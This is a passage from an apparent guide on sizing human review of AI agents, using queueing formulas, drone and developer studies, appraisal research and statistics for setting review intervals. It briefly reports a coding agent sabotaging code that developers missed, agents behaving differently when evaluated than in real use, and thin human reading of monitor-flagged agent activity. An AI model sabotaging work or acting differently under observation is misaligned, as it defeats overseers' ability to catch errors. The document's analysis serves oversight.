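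Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. People could not leave the robots alone for nearly that long. They saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Someone who opens an agent's trace every half hour out of worry has a neglect time of half an hour, even if checks are scheduled less often.

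Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They expected choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grew. A review that takes 20 minutes when a reviewer has one agent might therefore take 25 minutes when the reviewer has ten.

The agent's speed also makes a large difference. For an agent that works five times as fast as the analyst, the best interval between reviews was 1.1 hours (66 minutes), so one reviewer can handle at most 66 ÷ 20 + 1, or about four agents. In both cases the reviewer has to be available whenever agents are running, so agents can run day and night only if reviewers work in shifts.

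We can apply the formula to the team in the headline of Smith (2026), *Your next manager may have three employees and 19 agents. Who's accountable?* If each agent needs a 20-minute review after every 5.5 hours of work, the 19 agents would take up 109% of the manager's time, leaving none for the three employees.

### Why to plan for fewer than the ceiling

A reviewer can reach the ceiling only if agents need attention one at a time, with no gaps in between. In practice, two may need it at once, so one has to wait. That agent either stops and loses working time, or continues and may build on an error.

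If requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the average wait is

average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. With 20-minute reviews, the wait is 20 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 80 minutes at 80% and three hours at 90%. Small changes matter most near the limit. Baudin (2017), in *Saturation in manufacturing versus service*, points out that reducing an emergency doctor's workload from 99% to 98% of the available time halves the average wait.

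The idea of treating a supervisor as the server in a queue is decades old. A RAND study, *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, applied it to supervisors and workers in general. *A Production Function for Organizations Doing Case Work* (1982) measures quality by average delay and shows how to calculate the most cost-effective span of control, illustrating the method with figures from a welfare agency. It does not test whether the agency's clients were better off.

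The formula fits requests from a large pool. With a fixed team, an agent that is already waiting doesn't make another request, so the queue is shorter. The table shows the results for agents that work for an average of 5.5 hours, then stop until someone has reviewed them:

| Number of agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 49% | 14 minutes |
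| 13 | 69% | 28 minutes |
| 17 | 84% | 53 minutes |

At the limit of 17 agents, each spends about 13% of its time waiting. The reviewer still has some free time, because sometimes no agent needs a review.

If the operator staggers the agents' start times and every review takes about 20 minutes, hardly any agent has to wait for the reviewer. Approval prompts and questions still come at unpredictable times, so the reviewer needs to keep some time free for them.

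People also fail to notice that a machine needs them, and this can cause longer delays than the queue does. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in 30-minute sessions. When a drone needed help and the operator hadn't realized it, the delay averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay in easier sessions and 72% in harder ones. The researchers added the waiting time to the interaction time:

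fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

This lowered the predicted number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest for software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected. Software that warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes did badly, because operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

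The same reductions would bring the 17 agents down to between six and eleven. This is only an illustration, since each version of the software had just three operators and a drone mission is much faster than a sales forecast. The formula is also rough, because an operator can help one drone while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell present it as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction.

They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, the reviewer reaches 70% at about 13 agents. Nine is a sensible starting number here, because it leaves the reviewer half the day for questions, approvals and reviews that take longer than planned. If the reviewer still catches as many planted errors after a few weeks, the operator can add one or two agents and test again.

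### How many agents developers run

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at one research organization who run several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most each developer had ever run at once was usually between three and eight, although one had a way to hand small, separate problems to 20 sessions.

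Three is close to the ceiling of four for a fast agent, but the developers mainly started extra sessions to fill the time while another agent was working, so it doesn't show how many agents a person can manage. One who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 found the coordination and monitoring burdensome. They often failed to notice errors and requests for help, then came back to find an agent stuck.

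Interdependence between tasks limited how many agents they could handle, just as it limits how many people a manager can handle. Eleven of the 14 split up the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling it took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. The averages were:

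| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and, at their peak, ran about one more agent at once. The large gain in noticing problems is encouraging, since unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the drone experiment. But neither the increase in how in control developers felt nor the change in how well they thought their corrections worked was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 found the agents' output no easier or harder to verify with the tool.

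The tasks also left out reviewing and merging code, which are a large part of a reviewer's job. The experiment shows that a good overview lets people keep more agents busy, but not whether they can review more agents properly. There are signs that they may look less closely. One participant described tending to keep going and ask fewer follow-up questions when the tool presented a plan.

Some people direct many more agents. Long and colleagues cite a report from Cursor, which makes a coding agent, in which one engineer used a large group of agents to carry out a software migration that would otherwise have taken 18 months. Migrations are well suited to one person directing many agents, because agents can often convert similar pieces separately and compare the new software's behavior with the old. But the report is a vendor's success story, so it is weak evidence of how many errors the engineer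 caught.

Agents work so fast that human review is "very cursory", according to the management scholar Thomas Davenport, quoted in Shimabukuro (2026). The agents may still produce good work if automatic tests catch most of the mistakes. An operator who wants to know how many agents a reviewer can handle should therefore count only those whose work the reviewer has examined, which may be far fewer than the number running.

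### Adding a layer of supervising agents

When a company has too many workers for one manager, it usually adds a layer of supervisors. An operator can do the same by having agents review other agents' work and pass only some of it to a person.

Supervising agents can save the reviewer a lot of time. In the example, a reviewer who is busy half the time can handle about nine agents. If supervising agents do all the first reviews and pass on one in five, the same reviewer can cover about 44. If the reviewer also checks a random tenth of the work that the supervising agents approved, the number falls to about 31, still more than three times as many as without supervising agents.

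Extra layers have drawbacks in human organizations too. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs supervisors' wages against the harm from slow decisions, and finds that supervisors at lower levels should generally oversee more people. This difference between levels shrinks as wages matter less. Agents that supervise are likely to be cheap compared with human managers, so there may be little reason to give each of them a very large group.

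An added layer of supervision may also fail to provide feedback or review. American Airlines appointed ordinary employees as "lead agents" to help its overstretched supervisors. They helped direct operations, but their job did not include coaching or feedback, so workers still lacked guidance. A supervising AI agent that only assigns tasks and collects progress reports would leave a similar gap, because nobody would be comparing the work with its sources.

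The greater danger is that the supervising agent makes the same mistakes as the agents it reviews. In the shop, a supervising agent based on the same model may also read the headphone price as $4,000 and approve the forecast. If it explains the price column to nine other agents, all nine will start with the same mistake.

Suppose each supervising agent finds 70% of the errors it is able to recognize. The table compares supervisors that can recognize every kind of error, and miss errors independently, with supervisors that all fail to recognize the same half:

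| Layers of supervising agents | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if all share the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 9% | 55% |
| 3 | 3% | 51% |

If layers of review share a blind spot, adding more layers cannot bring the share of missed errors below 50%. An operator may feel much safer with three approvals on a forecast than with one, but have little reason to.

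Basing the supervising agent on a different model only partly helps, because different models often make the same mistakes. Giving it evidence that the worker didn't use, such as a list of known prices, is probably more effective. The operator can then plant errors in the work, as for human reviewers, to see which kinds the supervising agent misses.

Agents that supervise work also depend on people to act on their warnings. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code. So a warning should show the evidence, such as the price in the database next to the price on the website, so the person can check it in seconds.

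Requests to send, pay or delete something should still go straight to a person. They are usually too few to add much to the reviewer's load.

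## What reviewing costs

The longer each review takes, the fewer workers a reviewer can handle, but the reviewer's time is only part of the cost. Workers may also prepare for a review, stop work for it and behave differently because of it. The $30 per review in the earlier examples didn't include these effects on workers.

### Five costs and how to measure them

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
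| The reviewer's time | Time about ten reviews, from opening the files to writing down the result. Add any time spent on briefing and planning. |
| The worker's preparation | For two weeks, have people note the time they spend on summaries, slides and tidying up for a review. |
| Interruption | Note how long reviewer and worker each take to get back to what they were doing. |
| Waiting | Record when work is ready for review and when the worker can continue. Count only the hours when the worker has nothing else useful to do. |
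| Changes in behavior | Change the review frequency for some teams, chosen at random. Compare their output, errors and something the reviews don't cover, such as punctuality. |

The reviewer's time is easy to undercount because some of it is spent before there is anything to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers limited what an agent could do before giving it a task, planned the task with it, sometimes watched it work, and then reviewed the result. Long and colleagues report that in the ParallelPilot experiment, developers without the tool spent 27% of their time planning and dividing up the tasks.

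Interruptions affect the reviewer too. Those developers rated how much they felt they were switching between agents instead of making progress. The average was 3.81 out of 7 without the tool and 2.25 with it. But two of them said switching had helped them remember what each agent was doing.

### A weekly check-in compared with reviewing an agent

A manager who has a weekly half-hour check-in with each of eight people spends four hours a week in check-ins, or 10% of a 40-hour week. The eight people together spend another four hours, so the check-ins take eight of the team's 360 paid hours, or about 2%.

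If both people also spend 15 minutes preparing for each check-in and 10 minutes getting back to work afterward, the total rises to 14.7 hours, or 4%. The check-ins then save as much time as they take if they spare each of the eight people a little under two hours of wasted work a week. Annual appraisals take additional time.

If an agent needs 20 minutes of review for every 5.5 hours it runs, its review time is 6% of its running time. For an agent that runs day and night, that is about 10 hours of review a week, more than twice the time the manager spends on check-ins with eight people.

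Agents aren't necessarily harder to review than people. An analyst reviewed every 5.5 hours would need just as much reviewing per hour of work. A weekly check-in takes less time because the manager relies on people to catch most of their own mistakes and to ask for help in between.

### How people respond to being watched

Changes in behavior are the hardest cost to measure. They can also be a benefit, since some people work better when they know someone will check their work.

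Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, had people play a game in pairs. The first player had 120 units of money and decided how many to give up, and the second player received two units for each one given up. Before the first player decided, the second could require a minimum. Most first players gave less when the second player required a minimum, and most of those who gave less said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

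Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in a paper also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*, failed to replicate one version of the experiment. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four more repetitions with 476 people and largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but they were usually too small to cancel the benefit of setting a minimum. A review also differs from a minimum because it doesn't necessarily take away a choice.

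Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) comes closer to ordinary supervision. Bernstein hung curtains around a few production lines at a mobile phone factory in China, and output on those lines rose by as much as 10–15%. Workers had been hiding useful shortcuts from managers, and behind the curtains they could use and improve them. The factory still counted what each line produced, so the experiment is an argument against constantly watching people work but provides little evidence about checking their results.

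By contrast, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, found that some call-center employees cheated much more when monitoring seemed to fall, though many didn't. In the experiment, employees raised money by telephone and earned more when they recorded more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company called donors back to check, and the researchers varied how many of the false pledges employees heard about. Those who cheated much more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. A manager who cuts back on checks should therefore expect some people to cheat more, especially where staff feel badly treated.

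Checking one part of a job can also affect the rest. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved the quality of their work only when mistakes were harshly penalized, but it made the students considerably less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of them stole coins, and monitoring did not affect the theft rate.

On average, electronic monitoring seems to do little for performance. Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (2022). Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and small correlations with stress (0.11) and job satisfaction (−0.10). Performance could still rise in some workplaces and fall in others, as the curtains and the call centers suggest. The analysis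 covers software that records people's work, often continuously. A conversation every week or two may have quite different effects, since the check-ins in the supermarket experiment raised profits.

For a typical office, then, changes in behavior are a good reason to check finished work rather than watch people do it, but not to give up reviews.

### Which costs carry over to agents

Resentment has no established counterpart in agents. Long and colleagues name relationships, mutual accountability and professional development as parts of human supervision that may not apply to agents. Agents may still act differently when observed, for other reasons. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which agents behaved differently in real use than in evaluations, so it's safer to review ordinary runs than special demonstrations.

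Preparing to review an agent's work takes very little work, because the trace already exists. Waiting is still a drawback, but a different one than it is for people. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. Waiting for a person took up 92.3% of the time that sessions were open. Some gaps lasted overnight or longer, but the share was still 64.3% when the researchers capped each gap at one hour.

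An idle agent costs nothing, unlike an idle analyst paid $40 an hour, but pausing an agent makes its next step more expensive. The provider caches the text the agent has already processed, which makes it cheap to reuse, but only for a short time. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the same sessions that 96% of the text for a step came from the cache after a pause of less than a minute, 58% after 15 to 60 minutes, and 17% after more than an hour.

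The extra cost is small. A typical step in Claude Code reused about 126,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the prices *TraceLab* lists for recent Opus models, processing them costs about 6 cents with the cache and 79 cents without it, while the reviewer's 20 minutes cost $30. The bigger problem with a pause is that it delays whoever needs the result, especially when several agents are waiting for the same reviewer.

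### Reading is slower than writing

Reviewers have to read an agent's work just as they read a person's, and the reading is a bigger problem with agents. Zhu and colleagues found that, while generating text, Claude models wrote a median of 46.8 tokens per second and Codex wrote 33.9. Adults read about 238 words a minute, which Long and colleagues convert to roughly 5.3 tokens per second, so the agents wrote six to nine times as fast as a person reads.

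Agents don't write all the time, because they also wait for programs and searches to finish. The sessions in *TraceLab* contain 186.9 million tokens of output from 2,783 hours of work, or about 67,000 tokens an hour. That is still 3.5 times reading speed. At this rate, an agent writes about 370,000 tokens in 5.5 hours, which would take a person more than 19 hours to read. In a 20-minute review, the person could read about 6,400 tokens, or less than 2% of that output.

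The true share is somewhat higher, because part of the output (about 41% for Codex) is reasoning that the developer can't see. But the count leaves out the files and search results that the agent used, which a reviewer may also need to read. A 20-minute review is realistic only if the reviewer knows which small part of the work to open.

Code has the same imbalance. Long and colleagues cite rough 2026 estimates from Blake Crosley that agents write 140–200 lines of meaningful code a minute and a focused person reads 20–40. At those rates, a person needs three and a half to ten minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute.

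Cursor reported that running agents in parallel let a company double its weekly pull requests, the sets of changes that developers submit for review. Suppose ten developers each spend five hours a week reviewing pull requests. If the number doubles and each one gets the same attention, the team needs another 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. Without those hours, pull requests have to wait or get half as much attention.

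### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Two agents that are right equally often can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. A rule accepted answers above a set confidence level and sent the rest to a clinician.

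The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's cutoff and the other half to test whether the system and the clinician together were reliably right at least 76% of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the target, a person had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

The difference arose because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did. Based on the published results, about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. In 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would send 96 more to a person than Sonnet 5 would, adding 32 hours of reviewing at 20 minutes per case.

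No clinicians took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if they were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

Comparing agents by how much review they need to meet a single reliability target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were both right 66.4% of the time, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to when it was right, yet a person had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to repeat a few confidence values, which limits where the cutoff can be set. The nearest cutoff available for Qwen gave 87% reliability, far more than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values and needed a person to review every case. Operators choosing between agents should therefore compare them at several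 targets, using cases from their own work.

Saving time can also mean more errors. If a person handles all 1,000 cases at 20 minutes each, the work takes 333 hours, and at the assumed 90% accuracy, 100 answers are wrong. With Sonnet 5 and its reviewers, reviewing takes 99 hours, but about 144 answers are wrong.

### Whether delegation pays

To decide whether to delegate a task, a person can compare the time it would take to do it by hand with the total cost of using an agent. Let

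- H be the hours the task takes by hand;
- s the hours spent briefing the agent, and r the hours spent reviewing its work;
- a the agent's running cost, converted into hours of the person's pay;
- f the chance that the result is unusable;
- p the chance that the review finds this out;
- M the damage from an unusable result that gets through, also in hours.

If the person redoes by hand whatever the review rejects,

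cost of delegating = s + a + r + f × [pH + (1 − p)M].

Delegation is worthwhile when this is less than H. If a person's own mistakes are common or serious, H should also include their expected damage.

Take a sales forecast that would need eight hours by hand. Briefing takes half an hour. The agent works five times as fast as a person, so it runs for 1.6 hours. The sessions in *TraceLab* cost about $14.50 per hour of agent work, which makes $23, or a quarter of an hour of a $90-an-hour person's time. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon has a 13% chance of failing. If the review finds 70% of failures and each missed one costs 20 hours, the cost apart from reviewing is

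0.5 + 0.25 + 0.13 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 20) ≈ 2.3 hours.

Delegation therefore saves time as long as the review takes less than 5.7 hours. Reading everything the agent wrote in 1.6 hours would take about 5.6 hours, nearly all of the time saved.

The true failure rate may well be higher than the time horizon suggests, so it makes sense to try other values:

| Chance that the result is unusable | Longest review at which delegation still pays |
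|---|---|
| 13% | 5.7 hours |
| 30% | 3.8 hours |
| 50% | 1.5 hours |
| 60% | 17 minutes |

Above about 62%, doing the work by hand takes less time even if reviewing takes none. These limits are a little low, because correcting an agent and running it again is often faster than starting over by hand.

A review can also be too long to be worthwhile even though delegation still pays. Compared with accepting the result unread, a review saves M − H hours each time it finds a failure, so it is worth doing only if

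r < f × p × (M − H).

In the example, this limit is about 65 minutes. A three-hour review that still found only 70% of failures would take more time than it saved.

The damage from missed failures can matter more than the time spent reviewing. If each missed failure wasted 200 hours instead of 20, delegating the forecast would take longer than doing it by hand, however quick the review. Delegating would save time again if the review found 95% of failures and took less than about five hours.

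Short tasks leave much less time for review. Suppose a task takes half an hour by hand and 10 minutes to explain to an agent. Even if the agent almost never fails, doing the task oneself is faster if the review takes more than about 19 minutes. Grouping several such tasks under one briefing and one review can make delegation worthwhile again.

A team can collect the figures it needs by taking about 20 similar tasks and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to delegate it. If people choose instead, they will probably give the agent the easy tasks, and delegation will look better than it is. For each delegated task, the team should record the time spent on briefing, reviewing and repairs, including repairs to mistakes found later.

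## Using periodic performance reviews to decide how closely to supervise

A performance review covers dozens of tasks, so it can show, for example, that an analyst is reliable with sales data but too quick to trust unfamiliar databases. The manager can then change how much the analyst may do before someone looks at the work. An operator can do the same for an AI agent.

The decision can only be as good as the record behind it. For most employees, that record is mainly a supervisor's rating.

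### How much of a rating reflects the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, studied two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Each manager received ratings from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each cause:

| Cause | First group | Second group |
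|---|---|---|
| The rater's own habits | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's position, such as boss or subordinate, accounted for the small remainder. Who gave the rating therefore affected the score two to three times as much as the manager's performance did.

These ratings were meant to help managers develop. Ratings that affect pay may be less accurate. Few organizations reward supervisors for rating accurately, and *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) presents a debate in which opponents of ratings point out that supervisors often give high scores to keep relations friendly or to make their own team look good.

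Averaging several raters' scores helps if their rating habits differ. With four independent raters, the share that reflects performance would rise from 21% to about 52%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because bosses, peers and customers see different sides of a job and disagree in ways that don't average out.

Some disagreement between review scores and sales figures may be useful information. Cappelli and Conyon (2016), in *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, point out that a supervisor may ask two people in the same job to concentrate on different things, so the two could deserve different scores even if their sales are equal.

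### What appraisal scores predict

Cappelli and Conyon (2018) followed 4,408 managers, most of whom ran stores, at a large US retailer from 2001 to 2007. Once a year, supervisors scored each manager from 1 to 4 based on financial results and judgments such as how well the manager worked with others.

Employees with higher scores got larger raises and bonuses, were promoted more often, and were less likely to be demoted, be dismissed or resign. A score one standard deviation (0.38 points) higher was associated with a chance of promotion about five percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 8% a year. But company policy tied raises and bonuses to the score, so these associations are better evidence that the company acted on its appraisals than that the appraisals were accurate.

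Promotions provide a more informative test, because promoted managers always changed supervisors. If friendly relations with their old supervisors had inflated their scores, the scores should have dropped after the promotion. Instead, recently promoted managers tended to score higher than others.

One year's score accounted for only 33% of the variation in the next year's. After allowing for lasting differences between people, a manager who scored one point above their usual level could expect to be about 0.28 points above it a year later and 0.08 points above it after two years. Cappelli and Conyon conclude that a low score may be a poor guide to the following year, which weakens the case for dismissing the lowest scorers. For the same reason, one excellent year shouldn't permanently exempt anyone from checks.

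### Whether to keep formal appraisals

In *Performance appraisal and performance management*, DeNisi and Murphy (2017) reviewed a century of research on topics such as rating scales, rater training and how employees react to appraisals. Better scales and training had mixed success. DeNisi and Murphy later wrote that researchers had learned something about improving individual performance but still knew very little about whether this makes companies perform better.

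In *Performance evaluation will not die, but it should*, Murphy (2020) argues that organizations should consider evaluating employees only in the few situations where it helps, rather than evaluating everyone regularly. The paper gives four reasons: the way performance is distributed among employees, the lack of a reliable method for judging it, the limited use of the results to employees, and their limited use to organizations.

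Three years later, Murphy and DeNisi argued for repairing appraisals instead. They write that companies still have to decide whom to promote, dismiss or give a raise, and may have to defend those decisions in court. Without formal appraisals, employees would know less about the reasons for the decisions. Defenders of ratings in the 2016 debate add that managers judge people whether or not they write the judgment down, and that written comments alone are less reliable than scores.

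These positions are closer than they look on how much latitude to give someone. Even Murphy's 2020 proposal leaves room for an evaluation here, because it helps in deciding how closely to supervise. The evaluation doesn't need to produce a single score that also determines pay.

### The move to frequent conversations

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on formal appraisal, including goal-setting, reviews and ratings, and employees spend about 40. The 210 hours are roughly what the manager in the earlier example would spend on weekly half-hour check-ins with eight people. For a company with 10,000 employees, the total cost of formal appraisal can exceed $35 million a year.

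Adobe, Eli Lilly and Gap eliminated annual ratings. Deloitte cut its review to three short items, plus a fourth on promotion potential. One item asks whether the manager would always want this person on the team. Companies that give up the annual review usually replace it with more frequent conversations about performance.

Defenders of ratings reply that Deloitte's items are ratings too. Many companies that claim to have abolished ratings still have managers enter a number for each person's raise.

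There is very little controlled evidence on whether the reforms work. In 2016 the defenders said that no one had tested whether people work harder without ratings, and in 2023 Murphy and DeNisi were still asking for research on the effects of changing appraisals. They suspect that the trend is partly fashion, and cite a study in which companies that adopted popular management techniques performed no better than others, although their chief executives earned more. The supermarket experiment found that regular conversations can raise profits, but it didn't test the effect of dropping ratings.

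A manager who has to decide now how closely to supervise someone can avoid much of this dispute by counting errors in a random sample of that person's work. Someone still has to judge what counts as an error, but two people can check the same task and compare their answers. The manager should also decide in advance how reliable the work has to be, as Chatrath and colleagues do for agents.

### What an error-free record shows

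As with error-free hours, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n tasks without a consequential error is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 15% after 20 such tasks, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300.

Here n is the number of tasks someone checked. If the analyst finished 300 tasks last year and the manager checked 60 of them at random, n is 60. The limit depends on how many tasks the manager checks, not on their share of the total, so a fast agent doesn't need a larger sample than a slow one for the same limit.

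As with hours, missed errors raise the limit. If the reviewer finds 70% of errors, 60 clean tasks support only the claim that the error rate is below 7%. Relying on an agent's own warnings raises the limit further. Agents gave warnings in 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. At that rate, 60 runs without a warning would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 16%.

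### How much latitude a good record earns

The 3/n limit ignores what the manager knew beforehand. A Beta distribution combines earlier knowledge with the new record. It describes how plausible each success rate is, using two numbers, a and b, that work like counts of past successes and failures. The average success rate is

a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose similar agents have succeeded about 90% of the time, and the operator gives this as much weight as ten tasks. Then a is 9 and b is 1. Each new success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. After 40 successes in a row, the estimate is

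(9 + 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 49/50 = 98%.

This estimate is an average over the plausible success rates. The operator can be 95% sure only that the true rate is above 94%. One failure on the next task would lower the estimate to 49/51, or 96%, and nearly double the estimated error rate.

The result also depends on how much weight the earlier evidence gets. If the 90% came from 100 tasks very similar to the new ones, 40 successes would raise the estimate only to 93%. A weight of 10 tasks is reasonable when the earlier evidence comes from a different agent or employee.

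Because of the square root in the interval formula, a fourfold fall in the error rate only doubles the best interval. The table applies this to the worker with a 5.5-hour interval, assuming that each task takes two hours, so that one error in 10 tasks is one in 20 hours:

| Clean tasks checked | Estimated error rate per task | 95% upper limit | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28% | 5.5 hours |
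| 30 | 2.5% | 7.4% | 11 hours |
| 150 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 22 hours |
| 630 | 0.16% | 0.5% | 44 hours |

Each doubling takes much more evidence than the one before. If the manager checked every task, a person who works 40 hours a week would reach 30 tasks in a week and a half, 150 in about two months and 630 in about seven months. Checking one in five would take five times as long. An annual review would come much too late for the first doubling, and a monthly review would seldom add enough evidence to justify the final doubling.

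Waiting for clear evidence before reviewing less often does little harm, because reviewing at twice the ideal frequency raises the total cost by only 25%.

### How people give agents more latitude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

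This is probably because new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

These figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make those who remained look more trusting. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people changing that setting. In the later test with dangerous commands, people refused very few.

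Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A supervisor would hope to see interventions fall as results improve, but the drop could also mean that people were looking less closely.

Among customers who connected their own software to Anthropic's models, people were less involved in complex tasks, which seem to need their involvement most. A person was involved in some way in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

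Newer data suggest that latitude should also depend on the supervisor's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, with about 5 for novices in the subject and about 12 for experts. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Someone who knows the subject can give clearer instructions and see sooner when the agent is going wrong, so an operator without that knowledge shouldn't copy an expert colleague's review intervals.

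### How much latitude companies allow

Companies that build agents for regular use have been more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, including the builders of 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. Of these systems, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Some first released an agent only to employees, because errors did less harm inside the company and people were available to watch it.

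The answers date from 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed percentages. But *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on interviews at 12 companies, also found that companies were quite cautious. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, regular use went no higher than level 1 in seven companies, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code or analyzing faults, and people or tests checked the output before anything else relied on it.

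The companies that develop the most advanced models let AI do far more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the general direction and make the most important decisions.

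The report comes from Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, and it calls for government oversight. The 50 records can't show how often agents go wrong, because they come from a filtered set of flagged cases. If reviewers found no errors in a random sample of 300 records, that would support a rate below 1%, provided they could recognize the errors. Pistillo and colleagues attribute agents' growing latitude largely to competition, since each step that waits for a person slows the rest. A company under such pressure may give agents more latitude before anyone has collected a record that justifies it.

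### What should shorten the interval again

Upgrading to a new model version can break a working agent, even if the new model is better overall. Pan and colleagues found that instructions and tests often depend on how one model behaves. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. The agent's old performance record therefore no longer applies after an upgrade, but the operator can often replace it quickly by rerunning old tasks with known answers, excluding any whose answers are in the agent's notes. If the new version completes 60 of these tasks without an error, its error rate on that kind of task is probably below 5%.

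An agent that gains access to payments may make no more errors, but each error can do more damage. If the damage per hour is four times as high, the interval between reviews should halve, even if the agent's record is perfect. The agent may also misuse an unfamiliar tool, so the operator should check its first few uses separately.

When an analyst or agent takes on a new kind of task, the supervisor should shorten the review interval for that task only. Sixty clean sales forecasts are weak evidence of how well either will review a contract. For people, a promotion also counts as new work. Murphy and DeNisi recommend that employees in new roles, like novices, get feedback that makes the standards clear, while experienced employees may take the same comments as nagging.

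A single serious error changes the estimated error rate only moderately, but it may also show that the manager underestimated the damage an error can do or that earlier reviews missed something. It makes sense to shorten the interval between check-ins at once and investigate afterwards. If the cause is a single misread column, and the correction works on other cases, the worker can return to the old interval fairly quickly. If nobody can find the cause, the error could happen again in any task.

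### A rule for changing the interval

A manager or operator can estimate the error rate for each kind of task as

(errors found + 1) ÷ (tasks checked + 10).

This is the Beta calculation with a starting estimate of 90% success and a weight of ten tasks. The manager then compares the result with the rate that the current interval assumes:

| What has happened | What to do |
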